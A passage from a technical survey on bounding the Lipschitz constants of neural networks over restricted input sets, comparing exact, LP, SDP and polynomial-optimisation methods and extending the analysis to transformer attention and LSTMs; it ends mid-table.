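Jordan and Dimakis used the exact constants to measure the errors of faster methods. One of these, LipLP, is LipMIP without the whole-number requirement, so a neuron can be partly on. The first group of networks distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. These networks had three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and each pixel could change by up to 0.1. The second group was trained on synthetic data and had 10 inputs, each ranging from 0 to 1, and three hidden layers of 20 to 30 neurons.

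| Method | Error, digits (±0.1) | Time | Error, synthetic (0 to 1) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 1,000 sampled gradients | −42% | 0.3 s | −33% | 0.3 s |
| LipMIP | 0 | 69 s | 0 | 39 s |
| LipLP | +39% | 0.2 s | +362% | 0.03 s |
| FastLip | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% | 0.001 s |
| LipSDP-Network (global) | +114% | 21 s | +39% | 2.7 s |
| Product of norms (global) | +213% | under 1 ms | +997% | under 1 ms |

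The small boxes around the digits favour LipLP and FastLip, which use the input range. LipSDP ignores the range here, and its Euclidean bound is multiplied by √784 = 28 when converted to the largest-coordinate norm. On the synthetic data, the boxes cover the whole input range and many more neurons can switch. LipLP's bound is more than four times the true constant there, while the global LipSDP value is only 39% too high. A method that uses the input range can therefore do much worse than a stronger one that ignores it. But the LipSDP values come from the unsound variant, so valid bounds could be higher. The comparison also leaves out local LipSDP, which gave tighter bounds than LipLP in Hashemi and colleagues' test on a random network.

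Stopping LipMIP early still gives a valid upper bound, but it saves much time only if a loose bound is acceptable. In another test on synthetic data, a bound 70% too high took 15 seconds on average, a bound 9% too high took 51 seconds, and the exact constant took 60.

Jordan and Dimakis also varied the width of networks with two inputs. The exact constant over the unit square rose only slightly with width, while the error of the fast methods kept growing, so most of the increase in the bounds they gave came from looseness.

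### Linear bounds on the Jacobian

The method of Shi and colleagues, which gave the tightest bounds in the earlier comparison on MNIST images, is a compromise between LipMIP and the fast interval methods. Its sloping lines enclose the product of an undecided neuron's slope s and a Jacobian entry J. If J lies between p < 0 and q > 0, the lines are:

−p(J − q)/(q − p) ≤ sJ ≤ q(J − p)/(q − p).

For p = −1.5 and q = 1.5, the lines are (J − 1.5)/2 and (J + 1.5)/2, which are 1.5 apart. RecurJac's constants are −1.5 and 1.5, which are 3 apart. The lines also depend on J, so terms with opposite signs can partly cancel during back-substitution through the later layers.

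These lines are the tightest possible for each neuron, but they do not always give the tightest final bound. On a network of depth 2 and width 32, they gave a bound of 16.00, RecurJac gave 15.45, and the exact constant was 15.42.

Branch and bound then removes much of the remaining slack. Like ExLipBaB, it always splits the case with the largest upper bound. To split a case, it fixes the slope of the neuron that it estimates would tighten the bound most.

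The next table shows how the result depends on the size of the input box. The network has 16 inputs, three layers and a width of 64. All the constants use the largest change in any coordinate.

| Box | LipMIP (exact) | Time | Lines only | Time | Lines and splitting | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.01 | 15.49 | 8 s | 15.49 | 4 s | 15.49 | 5 s |
| ±0.05 | 15.71 | 404 s | 16.00 | 5 s | 15.82 | 14 s |
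| ±0.1 | unfinished | 1,000 s | 17.45 | 6 s | 16.30 | 14 s |
| ±0.2 | unfinished | 1,000 s | 40.34 | 6 s | 32.70 | 60 s |

The true constant cannot decrease as the box grows, so at ±0.1 it lies between 15.71 and 16.30. Shrinking the box from ±0.1 to ±0.01 therefore lowers the network's sensitivity by at most 5%. The bound from lines alone falls by 11%, so more than half of that drop comes from the bound getting closer to the true constant. At ±0.2, this bound exceeds the global product of norms, 33.02.

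At ±0.05 the method had nothing left to split well before its 60-second limit, but its bound was still 0.7% too high. This is probably because it splits each pre-activation interval without checking whether any input produces the resulting combination of on and off neurons. ExLipBaB does check this, which takes longer but makes its answer exact.

An exact search stopped early can give a looser bound than a quick method. On a network of depth 8 and width 32, LipMIP's upper bound was 18,938 after 1,000 seconds, while the product of norms was 181. Linear relaxation gave 35.6 in 22 seconds, and a minute of splitting lowered this to 30.3. Linear relaxation also scales to much larger networks. On a CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional layers, it gave a bound of about 1 million in 30 seconds, compared with 365 million from the product of norms. Shi and colleagues say that networks with tens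 of convolutional layers are still out of reach.

Branching can also be combined with semidefinite programming. Kuang and colleagues mention a 2026 method by Biertümpfel and co-authors that wraps an exponential-time algorithm around a semidefinite program to reduce some of its slack.

### Proving that a prediction rises with a feature

Bounds on the individual entries of the Jacobian can also prove monotonicity, meaning that a prediction only rises, or only falls, as one feature increases. Shi and colleagues tested this on the Adult dataset, where a network predicts from personal data whether someone has a high income. The network had four layers and 512 neurons per hidden layer.

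For each of 100 people, they let one feature range from its lowest to its highest value in the dataset and kept the others fixed. They then bounded the derivative of the high-income score with respect to that feature. If the lower bound is positive over the whole range, the score provably rises with the feature for that person.

| Feature | Proven to rise, RecurJac | Proven to rise, Shi and colleagues |
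|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per week | 95% | 98% |
| Education | 55% | 58% |
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |

Neither method proved that the score falls with any feature. When a method fails to prove that the score rises with a feature, the score may fall somewhere in the range, or the bound may be too loose.

An exact calculation could probably settle these cases despite the network's size. When only one feature varies, the input set is a line segment, which usually crosses far fewer linear regions than a box with many varying inputs does. The calculation can follow the segment from one switching point to the next and check the sign of the derivative on each piece.

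## Putting the input set directly into the optimisation

In the SDP methods described so far, the input set affects the calculation only through the slope bounds α and β. One could also try to add the set to the SDP as a constraint with its own multiplier. In LipSDP this fails for ordinary boxes and balls but works for linear balances between inputs. Other optimisation problems can include the set directly because they bound a different quantity.

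### Why limiting the difference does not help

If all inputs lie in a ball of radius R, two of them differ by at most r = 2R, so r² − ‖Δx‖² ≥ 0. Suppose we multiply this inequality by a number τ ≥ 0 and add it to LipSDP's condition, as with the slope inequalities:

‖W₁Δa‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + S + τ(r² − ‖Δx‖²) ≤ 0 for all Δx and Δa.

When Δx and Δa are zero, every term except τr² vanishes, so the condition requires τr² ≤ 0 and therefore τ = 0. The same argument rules out separate limits on each coordinate of Δx.

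This limit would not help a better calculation either. On a convex set, the local Lipschitz constant L(X) depends only on arbitrarily short steps, as the earlier proof with the Jacobian showed, so considering only pairs of points within r of each other leaves it unchanged.

Including both inputs x and y in the SDP, instead of only their difference, does not solve the problem. A box with limits lᵢ and hᵢ gives the inequality (xᵢ − lᵢ)(hᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ 0 for each input coordinate. When x = y, the input and output differences are zero, so any term added to the Lipschitz condition must also be zero. But this product is positive when x = y is strictly inside the box, so its multiplier must again be zero.

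### Linear balances

An equation between the inputs passes this test. For example, if a pump splits a fixed total flow among several tanks, the inflows satisfy Ax = c for a known matrix A and vector c, so the difference between any two input vectors satisfies AΔx = 0.

If the columns of a matrix N form an orthonormal basis for the solutions of AΔx = 0, each solution can be written as Δx = Nw, with ‖Δx‖ = ‖w‖. It is therefore enough to replace W₀ with W₀N in LipSDP. The condition now has to hold for fewer differences, so the bound cannot rise.

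The function f = x₁ + x₂ has Lipschitz constant √2. If x₁ + x₂ is fixed, f is constant and its Lipschitz constant is 0. This drop is entirely a real fall in sensitivity. Restricting the inputs to a box would not lower the constant, because a linear function is equally steep everywhere.

For a convex set, equations of this kind are the only information about Δx that can tighten the bound. If the set has an interior, the differences between its points include short steps in every direction, and a Lipschitz constant depends only on the directions of these steps.

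A balance can also narrow the pre-activation intervals. Take the neuron tanh(3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃), with each inflow between 0 and 1. Its pre-activation lies between 0 and 6, so β = 1, and the Lipschitz constant is the length of the weight vector, √14 or 3.74. If the inflows must add up to 1, the differences between any two inputs add up to zero. Subtracting the average weight, 2, from every weight then doesn't change the difference in pre-activation, and it leaves (1, 0, −1), with length 1.41. The pre-activation now lies between 1 and 3, so β falls to 0.42 and the constant to 0.59. A small linear program finds this narrower interval, which interval arithmetic would miss.

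The balance has to hold exactly, for the perturbed input as well as the original. If the total can vary even slightly, the set has an interior and the constant of x₁ + x₂ returns to √2. Independent sensor errors also break the balance, even if the true flows satisfy it. One can then use separate constants for the parts of Δx along and across the balance. For x₁ + x₂, the constant is 0 along the balance and √2 across it, so a small error in the total causes only a small change in the output.

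### Quadratic constraints on the inputs

A box constraint can have a positive multiplier if the SDP bounds the network's output instead of a Lipschitz constant. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) does this with an SDP called DeepSDP. It includes the constant 1 alongside the inputs and activations, so it can express inequalities with constant terms.

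The network f(x) = ReLU(x − ½), with x between −1 and 1, shows how the proof works. Its largest output is ½. Write a for the neuron's output and u = x − ½ for its pre-activation. The box gives 1 − x² ≥ 0. ReLU satisfies a(a − u) = 0, since the output is either 0 or u, and an equation can have a multiplier of either sign. With multipliers 1 and −4, we get

2(a − ½) + (1 − x²) − 4a(a − x + ½) = −(2a − x)² ≤ 0.

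The second term is never negative on the box and the third is zero, so a ≤ ½. At x = 0, the box term is 1, but the claim a ≤ ½ has slack and contributes a term of −1, which offsets the box term. A Lipschitz condition has no slack when x = y.

DeepSDP accepts several kinds of input set:

- A box requires one multiplier per input. Multiplying limits from different inputs gives further valid inequalities, more than 1.2 million for 784 inputs, but they did not tighten the bounds in the paper's tests.
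- A polytope, described by m linear inequalities, requires a multiplier for each pair of them, or m(m − 1)/2 in total. The products describe any bounded polytope with an interior exactly.
- An ellipsoid requires only one multiplier.
- A zonotope is the image of a cube under a linear map plus a shift. It suits inputs that a few underlying factors determine.

The SDP also uses pre-activation intervals to identify ReLU neurons that are always on or always off, so the input set enters the optimisation twice. The SDP can couple two different neurons by applying slope restriction to their pre-activations and outputs at the same input. This coupling is valid, unlike the one in the LipSDP-Network variant, because both neurons have the same activation function, so the inequality compares two points on one graph.

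On random ReLU networks with 10 inputs, each within 0.2 of 1, DeepSDP's average upper bound on the output was 1.12 for one hidden layer. The exact maximum, computed with an integer program, was 1.07, and a linear-programming relaxation gave 1.81. With two hidden layers, the exact value was 2.04, DeepSDP gave 2.52 and the linear program gave 7.62. With five layers, there was no exact value to compare against. DeepSDP gave 219 in under three minutes, and the linear program gave about 3,000.

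One can certify a classification without a Lipschitz constant by computing an upper bound, over the perturbation set, on each other class's score minus the predicted class's score. If every upper bound is negative, no perturbation in the set can change the classification.

Fazlyab and colleagues also apply DeepSDP to the double integrator from the section on feedback controllers, with a slightly smaller network. They bound the next state over a box and check that it stays inside the box. The largest box that passed has a half-width of 0.65, 91% of the 0.714 limit derived earlier for any controller. The result proves that the state stays in the box, but not that it converges to zero.

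### LiPopt

To use the input set in a Lipschitz bound, one can work with the Jacobian instead of with pairs of inputs. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, introduce a method of this kind called LiPopt. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, they maximise

tᵀW₀ᵀ diag(s) W₁ᵀ,

where t is the direction of a small input step and s holds the slopes of the hidden neurons. They measure input changes by the largest change in any coordinate, so each entry of t lies between −1 and 1. Each slope lies between 0 and 1, or between tighter limits if the input range is known. The expression is a polynomial in t and s, and each further layer raises its degree by one.

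Finding the exact maximum of such a polynomial is NP-hard, so LiPopt looks for a proof that the polynomial p never exceeds some number λ. It writes λ − p as a sum of products of quantities that are known not to be negative, with nonnegative weights. For tanh(2x) − tanh(x) with x between −0.5 and 0.5, the slope of the first tanh is at most 1 and that of the second at least 0.786. For a positive step, the identity

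1.214 − (2s₁ − s₂) = 2(1 − s₁) + (s₂ − 0.786)

proves the bound of 1.21 that LipSDP gave earlier.

Larger networks require products of several factors. At level k of the hierarchy, LiPopt allows products of degree up to k and finds their weights by linear programming. Raising k adds products, so the bound cannot get worse, and the bound converges to the polynomial's maximum. That maximum may still exceed the Lipschitz constant because the slopes vary independently. For networks with one input and one hidden layer, LipSDP already attains this maximum, so LiPopt cannot improve on it.

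The linear programs grow quickly with each level. For an MNIST network with 100 hidden neurons, the second level has about 1.5 million weights and the third about 930 million. Latorre and colleagues reduce these numbers by multiplying together only variables that lie on paths to the same neuron in the last hidden layer. The reduction is largest in networks with few connections.

LiPopt was tested on an MNIST network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons and 95% of its weights removed. For the score of the digit 8, it gave global bounds of 94.6 at level 3 and 88.3 at level 4. The largest sampled gradient was 84.2, so the level-4 bound is at most 5% above the true constant. The product of norms gave a bound of 691.5.

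In the local version, the input set enters only through the slope limits. Latorre and colleagues saw the ability to use a restricted input set as an advantage over LipSDP, because they knew of no clear way to use one in LipSDP. The local slope bounds of Hashemi and colleagues provide a way. In LiPopt's tests on random networks, the local upper bounds were clearly below the global ones, but the paper shows them only as curves.

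### Adding the inputs to the polynomial problem

Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, go further and keep the input x in the problem as an unknown. They describe the slope s of a ReLU neuron with pre-activation z by two polynomial constraints:

s(s − 1) = 0 and (s − ½)z ≥ 0.

The first constraint allows the slope to be only 0 or 1, and the second matches the slope to the sign of z. The box adds a quadratic inequality for each input. The slopes can no longer vary independently, because they must all match the same x.

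This excludes the impossible combination that made LipSDP loose on f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x + 1). The bound of 3 requires s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0. The constraints imply s₁x ≥ 0 and (1 − s₂)(x + 1) ≤ 0. Multiplying the first by 1 − s₂ and the second by s₁, then subtracting, gives

s₁(1 − s₂) ≤ 0.

So s₁ cannot be 1 while s₂ is 0. The slope 3s₁ − s₂ is then at most 2, which is the true Lipschitz constant.

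The description is not always exact. Like the integer program LipMIP, it can overestimate the Lipschitz constant when several neurons switch at the same input, as in ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x).

Chen and colleagues solve the problem approximately with Lasserre's hierarchy, a sequence of SDPs. Their small example is to minimise x₁x₂ subject to x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. The first step replaces each product by a new unknown: y₁₂ for x₁x₂, y₁₁ for x₁² and y₂₂ for x₂². The objective and the constraint are then linear, but the unknowns have lost their connection to x₁ and x₂. To restore part of it, arrange them in a matrix:

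```
⎡ 1    x₁    x₂  ⎤
⎢ x₁   y₁₁   y₁₂ ⎥
⎣ x₂   y₁₂   y₂₂ ⎦
```

If the new unknowns equal the products, this matrix has rank one and no negative eigenvalues. The SDP keeps only the eigenvalue condition, which implies y₁₂² ≤ y₁₁y₂₂. Since y₁₁ + y₂₂ ≤ 1, y₁₂ cannot be below −½, which is also the true minimum.

This first level of the hierarchy is called Shor's relaxation. Higher levels add unknowns for products of more factors, together with products of the constraints. For networks with hundreds of inputs, even the full second level is too large. Chen and colleagues' method, HR-2, therefore uses second-level constraints only within small groups of variables, such as one neuron's slope and pre-activation, and first-level constraints for everything else. It still gives valid upper bounds but leaves out products such as s₁(1 − s₂)x, which combine two neurons with the input.

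On a random network with 80 inputs and 80 fully connected hidden neurons, HR-2 gave a global bound of 2.68 in about 10 seconds. LiPopt's third level gave 4.68 in 71 seconds, and its fourth level ran out of memory. The largest sampled gradient was 1.86. (*Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2022), a book that restates these results, gives the times in seconds.) On a sparser network, where each neuron had at most 20 connections, LiPopt's fourth level gave a slightly tighter bound than HR-2, 1.43 compared with 1.45, but took 128 seconds instead of 3.

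They then compared global and local bounds for one score of a trained MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons. For the "global" bound, they let each pixel range from −10 to 10, which includes every valid image.

| Method | Range ±10 | Time | Range ±0.1 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shor's relaxation | 17.85 | 0.8 h | 16.07 | 1.2 h |
| HR-2 | 14.56 | 3.4 h | 12.70 | 5.7 h |
| Sampled gradients (lower bound) | 9.69 | – | 8.20 | – |

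For this network, restricting the pixels to ±0.1, a hundredfold smaller range, lowers the HR-2 bound by 13%. Replacing Shor's relaxation with HR-2 on the same small box lowers the bound by more, 21%, entirely by removing slack.

It is unclear how much of the 13% reduction is a real fall in sensitivity. The largest sampled gradient falls by 1.49, while the HR-2 bound falls by 1.86, so most of the reduction could be real. But with 784 inputs, 50,000 random points can easily miss the steepest region in either box.

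The bounds take a long time to compute, but this matters less if one calculation can be used for many inputs. Chen and colleagues bounded the difference between each pair of class scores over a single box, with every pixel between −2 and 2. They used the resulting 45 bounds for all 10,000 MNIST test images. They certified 90.2% of the images against changes of up to 0.05 per pixel and 67.6% against changes of up to 0.1, compared with 65% for an earlier method at the larger limit.

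If each bound took as long as the one for ±10, all 45 would take about six days. Solving a separate local problem for every image and rival, at 5.7 hours each, would take almost 60 years. The shared box could also have been smaller, because valid images changed by at most 0.1 have pixels between −0.1 and 1.1. Using that range could lower the true constants further.

### Measuring change from one fixed input

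A certificate for one image only has to limit how far the output can move from its value at that image. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) consider ReLU networks with one hidden layer and bound C, the largest output change within a distance ε of the chosen input x₀. They call C the local Lipschitz constant, although they do not divide it by the distance.

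Let z₀ be the output at x₀ and z the output at x. The SDP proves C ≤ c by showing that

‖z − z₀‖² − c² + τ(ε² − ‖x − x₀‖²) + R ≤ 0,

where R is a weighted sum of ReLU constraints and is never negative for the real network. At x = x₀, this requires τε² + R ≤ c². The limit on the distance can therefore have a positive multiplier, unlike in LipSDP, because c² does not vanish when the two inputs coincide.

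For R, they use the fact that a ReLU neuron's output a and the difference a − u between its output and its pre-activation are both nonnegative. These quantities for all neurons, together with the number 1, form a vector v with no negative entries. A symmetric matrix Q is called copositive if xᵀQx ≥ 0 for every vector x without negative entries, so every copositive matrix gives a valid inequality vᵀQv ≥ 0. Testing whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete, so the SDP uses only matrices whose entries are all nonnegative. These still include all the ReLU multipliers of DeepSDP.

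The bound can be loose because the ReLU constraints hold for all inputs, not only those near x₀. For ReLU(x − ½) with x₀ = 0 and ε = 1, the true C is ½. But the network has slope 1 for large x, so the inequality can hold there only if τ ≥ 1. At x = 0 it then requires c ≥ 1, twice the true value. The earlier DeepSDP proof gave exactly ½ on the same range because it bounds the output instead of its square. Adding the constraint that the neuron's output lies between 0 and ½ on the ball would fix the loose bound.

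### Testing whether the bound is exact

Every SDP has a companion problem called its dual. Here, the dual's unknown is a matrix H whose entries each stand for a product of two quantities from the list (1, x, a). Ebihara and colleagues prove that the bound is exact if the optimal H has rank one.

The proof uses the fact that a rank-one H whose first entry is 1 comes from a single list (1, x*, a*). The constraints on H then require that x* lies within ε of x₀, that a* and a* − u* have no negative entries, and that their product is zero for each neuron. Only the true ReLU outputs at x* satisfy these conditions. The network's output at x* therefore changes by exactly the bound, so x* is a worst-case input.

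If H has a higher rank, the test is inconclusive. In practice, a solver returns eigenvalues that are small but not exactly zero, so someone has to decide which to treat as zero. Running x* through the network avoids that decision. If the output change matches the bound, the bound is exact up to rounding.

A random network with three inputs and six hidden neurons passed the test. For ε = 0.1, the bound and the output change at x* were both 0.1088. The calculation took 0.05 seconds.

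Ebihara and colleagues also tested the MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons that Chen and colleagues had used. The full SDP was too large, but only 26 neurons can switch between on and off within a distance of 0.1 of the chosen image. They therefore removed the neurons that stay off and treated those that stay on as linear, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged in this ball. The smaller SDP took 38 minutes and gave a bound of 0.1416, which the rank test again showed to be exact.

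The decision is safe because the winning score can lose its lead only if the output moves by at least 0.1485. The bound of 0.1416 is exact for this ball, so no other calculation could lower it. However, the ball is so small that if all 784 pixels change equally, each can change by less than one grey level.

### Comparing the methods

The table shows the size of each problem for the same network, which has 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 500 ReLU neurons. The counts follow from the formulations and are rounded.

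| Method | What it bounds | Input set | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP with local slopes | Lipschitz constant | Any set that gives intervals | 500 |
| DeepSDP, neurons not coupled | Output values | Box, polytope, zonotope or ellipsoid | 2,300 for a box |
| LiPopt, level 3, before using sparsity | Lipschitz constant | Any set that gives intervals | 2.8 billion |
| HR-2 | Lipschitz constant | Box in the tests; polynomial inequalities in general | At least 3.3 million |
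| Ebihara and colleagues | Change from one input | Euclidean ball | 500,000, or 1,400 with 26 undecided neurons |

The published results cannot be ranked by tightness, even for the MNIST network that two of the papers share. HR-2's local bound of 12.70 is for one score and measures input change by the largest change in any pixel. The exact value of 0.1416 is for all ten scores together, over a Euclidean ball of radius 0.1. The corners of a ±0.1 box around the same image are 28 times as far from the image as the edge of that ball.

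The choice of method therefore depends mainly on the question. For a single image and a small ball, the method of Ebihara and colleagues can prove that its answer is exact. A single set of HR-2 bounds can be reused for many images within one known range. DeepSDP suits questions about output limits, such as whether a controller's next state stays in a box.

Any of these methods can include a known linear balance. In LipSDP, each independent balance equation also removes one row and one column from the matrix, making the calculation slightly smaller.

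## Networks that have no finite global bound

The networks in the earlier sections all had a finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so a known input range could only tighten an existing bound. Some widely used networks have no finite global constant because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input.

A simple function with no finite global Lipschitz constant is x². The line through its graph at x and y has slope x + y, which can be arbitrarily large. If x and y both lie between −R and R, the slope is at most 2R in absolute value, so the Lipschitz constant is 2R and grows in proportion to the range. The constant also depends on where the interval lies. On the interval from 9 to 10 it is 20, ten times its value on the wider interval from −1 to 1.

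The product xy has Lipschitz constant √2 R when x and y both lie between −R and R. LipSDP can handle this product by writing it as ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4 and treating each square as a neuron. The slopes of these neurons are bounded, by ±4R, only because the input range is limited. LipSDP then gives a bound of 2R, which is 41% too high because it treats x + y and x − y as if both could reach ±2R at once.

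Since L is infinite for these functions, a finite L(X) always means that the function is less sensitive on X than over its whole domain. The remaining questions are how close a computed bound is to L(X) and whether L(X) is small enough to be useful.

### Why attention has no global constant

Attention is the operation with which a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, combines information from different places in a sequence. Its input is a list of n vectors x₁, …, xₙ, called tokens. Output i is a weighted average of all the tokens, multiplied by a matrix V:

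yᵢ = V(Pᵢ₁x₁ + … + Pᵢₙxₙ), where Pᵢⱼ is proportional to exp((Axᵢ)·xⱼ).

The weights Pᵢⱼ are positive and sum to 1 for each i. The network learns the matrix A. This version is called dot-product attention because its scores, (Axᵢ)·xⱼ, are products of tokens.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that it has no global Lipschitz constant. Their argument works with single numbers as tokens. Take A = V = 1 and the three tokens 0, R and −R. The first token's scores are all zero, so it gives every token a weight of 1/3 and its output is 0. If it moves slightly towards R, the weights shift towards R as well, and they shift faster the further apart the other tokens are. The derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is the variance of the tokens plus 1/3, or

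(2R² + 1)/3.

For R = 10 this is 67. Moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to 5.8. The output always stays between −R and R, but a tiny change in the input can move it across much of that range. Kim and colleagues also show that adding biases does not solve the problem.

"The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention" proposes replacing the dot product in self-attention with the negative squared distance between transformed tokens. If both tokens are transformed by the same matrix, the layer has a finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Its Euclidean bound grows slightly faster than √n, where n is the number of tokens. For 100 tokens, the bound is about 115 times a factor that depends only on the weights and the layer's dimensions.

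### Tokens confined to a ball

Most trained transformers use the dot product, so a finite bound for them needs a limit on the tokens. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, assume that every token has length at most R. Their proof gives

L ≤ √3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n).

The theorem in the main text uses 4n + 1 instead of n + 1, which is valid but looser. The bound grows with the square of the radius and with the square root of the number of tokens. It also holds for masked attention, where each token gives weight only to itself and earlier tokens, as in text generators.

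The square root of n is not an artefact of the proof. Suppose all tokens but one give nearly all their weight to the remaining token. Moving that token by a distance d moves n − 1 outputs by almost d each, and the Euclidean length of the total change is almost √(n − 1) · d. Castin and colleagues show that such arrangements exist unless the sequence is extremely long compared with e to the power R². For that case they give a second bound, which does not depend on n but grows exponentially in R²:

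L ≤ ‖V‖ (1 + 3‖A‖R²) exp(2‖A‖R²).

With ‖V‖ = ‖A‖R² = 1, the second bound is 29.6 and is smaller than the first beyond 145 tokens. With ‖A‖R² = 10, it doesn't become smaller until almost 10¹⁸ tokens.

These bounds describe the worst arrangement in the ball, and most arrangements are far less sensitive. If the first token in the example is at 0.5 instead of 0, it gives 99% of its weight to the token at 10, and a small move hardly changes the weights. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derive a bound on the Jacobian norm that takes this into account:

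‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖m),

where X is the matrix of tokens, P is the matrix of weights and m measures how quickly the weights can shift. If p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights of a token, its contribution to m is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). This is 0.5 when two tokens share the weight equally, and close to zero when one token takes nearly all of it or when many tokens share it evenly. On a large image transformer, this estimate of m was on average 3.5% too high, compared with 85% for an earlier formula.

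The table applies both bounds to the tokens t, 10 and −10.

| First token t | Jacobian norm | Yudin and colleagues | Castin and colleagues, whole ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 134 | 346 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 8.2 | 346 |

The lower values in the second row apply only at t = 0.5. Over any ball around that point that includes t = 0, the Lipschitz constant is at least 67. To use the formula of Yudin and colleagues over such a ball, one must first bound the weights throughout it, much as LipSDP needs pre-activation intervals. They instead use the formula as a training penalty, which improved measures of robustness to attacks on two image datasets but provides no certificate.

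Castin and colleagues also measured Jacobian norms in the language models BERT and GPT-2, on passages of up to 100 tokens. In BERT and in an untrained GPT-2, the norm grew roughly with the fourth root of the sequence length on real text, and with the square root on inputs constructed to make the norm large. They constructed these inputs from the theory because gradient ascent gave poor results, which suggests that a failed search is weak evidence about the true constant of an attention layer. In the trained GPT-2, the norm could grow faster than the square root of the sequence length on real text. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the magnitude of the token vectors also changed with the length of the passage.

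### What layer normalisation does to the radius

Most transformers normalise the tokens before each attention layer, so the learned scales and shifts determine R for any input, without an assumption about the data. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm rescales each token to length √d, where d is its number of entries, and then applies a learned scale. With d = 768 and scales of 1, R = √768 ≈ 27.7. Castin and colleagues measured the same value in the untrained GPT-2.

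However, normalisation moves the difficulty to an earlier step. RMSNorm magnifies a change perpendicular to a token of length r by √d/r, which grows without limit as r approaches zero. Brau and colleagues describe the same problem for layer normalisation as the variance of a token's entries approaches zero. Castin and colleagues suggest bounding RMSNorm and attention together by applying their formula with R = 1, but this covers only the attention step. Implementations usually add a small constant to the variance before taking the square root. A constant of 10⁻⁵ limits the gain to about 316, which is too large to be useful. A lower limit on token length would help more. If every token has length at least 10, RMSNorm with d = 768 and scales of 1 magnifies changes by at most 2.8.

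Another option is to shorten only the tokens whose norm exceeds R. *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) suggests this projection onto a ball as a simple way to control an attention layer's regularity. The projection never increases the distance between two points and leaves shorter tokens unchanged, so it avoids the large gain near zero.

One can also argue that text inputs must be bounded because there are only finitely many possible ones. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) uses this argument to justify its use of the ball bound. The argument ensures that some finite R exists, but not that the resulting constant is small.

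### Can the attention bounds certify anything?

Castin and colleagues report a lower bound on ‖A‖R² of about 100 to 1,000 for trained BERT and GPT-2. With ‖A‖R² = 100, ‖V‖ = 1 and 100 tokens, their formula gives a Lipschitz bound of 1,741 for a single attention head, one of the several averages that a layer computes in parallel. By the plain margin formula, a margin of 1 at the head's output then gives a certified radius of 0.0004. For comparison, token vectors in the BERT layers they tested have lengths of about 15 to 22.

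Much of this sensitivity can be real. In BERT, each head's matrix A has 768 rows and columns but a rank of at most 64, so A maps many full-length tokens to zero. Such a token gives all tokens equal weight, like the token at 0 in the scalar example. Suppose the other 99 tokens are split between two opposite points at distance R from the origin, in the direction to which A maps the inputs it stretches most. If V preserves that direction, the Jacobian norm is about 99. For a margin of 1, even the exact Lipschitz constant over all normalised tokens could therefore not certify a radius above 0.007. A whole transformer has many such layers in sequence.

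Useful certificates would therefore have to be limited to small neighbourhoods around actual inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They think Lipschitz versions of attention are better for stabilising training than for certification.

### How an input range limits an LSTM's memory

Recurrent networks with gates also multiply input-dependent quantities, which the plain tanh networks in the tank experiment did not. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) stores information in a cell state c and passes on a hidden state h:

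cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ and hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ).

The forget gate f, the input gate i and the output gate o are sigmoids of the current input u and the previous hidden state, so they lie between 0 and 1. The candidate g is a tanh of the same quantities. All products are elementwise.

If the initial cell state can be any number, the product fₜcₜ₋₁ has no finite Lipschitz constant. Starting from a known cell state gives a finite constant for each sequence length, because each step adds at most 1 to the magnitude of each entry of c. But if the inputs are unlimited, the forget gate can be arbitrarily close to 1, so the cell state can keep growing and the constant can grow without limit as the sequence gets longer.

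Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, use an input range to prevent this. If every input is between −u_max and u_max, the forget gate's pre-activation is at most the largest row sum of |W_f|u_max + |U_f| + |b_f|, where W_f and U_f are the gate's weights on the input and the hidden state, and b_f is its bias. The sigmoid of this number is a ceiling F for the forget gate, and F is below 1. With similar ceilings I and G for the input gate and the candidate, a cell entry that starts within

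C = IG/(1 − F)

stays there, because the next value is at most FC + IG = C.

For two sequences, write c and c′ for their cell states and f and f′ for their forget gates. The difference between the products splits into two parts:

fc − f′c′ = f(c − c′) + c′(f − f′).

The first part is at most F times the old difference. The second is at most C times the change in the gate, and a sigmoid changes by at most a quarter of the change in its pre-activation. Without the bound C, the second part could be arbitrarily large.

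An LSTM with one cell shows how strongly the result depends on the range. Let f be the sigmoid of u + 1, keep the input gate at 1/2, and let g = tanh(u). For inputs between −1 and 1, F is the sigmoid of 2, or 0.881, and C = 0.5 · 0.762/0.119 = 3.19. The split above gives

|Δcₜ| ≤ 0.881|Δcₜ₋₁| + (3.19/4 + 1/2)|Δuₜ|.

If the inputs differ by at most d at every step, the cell states differ by at most (1.30/0.119)d = 10.9d in the long run. The next table compares this bound with the true constant for three ranges.

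| Range of u | F | C | Bound from the ceilings | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
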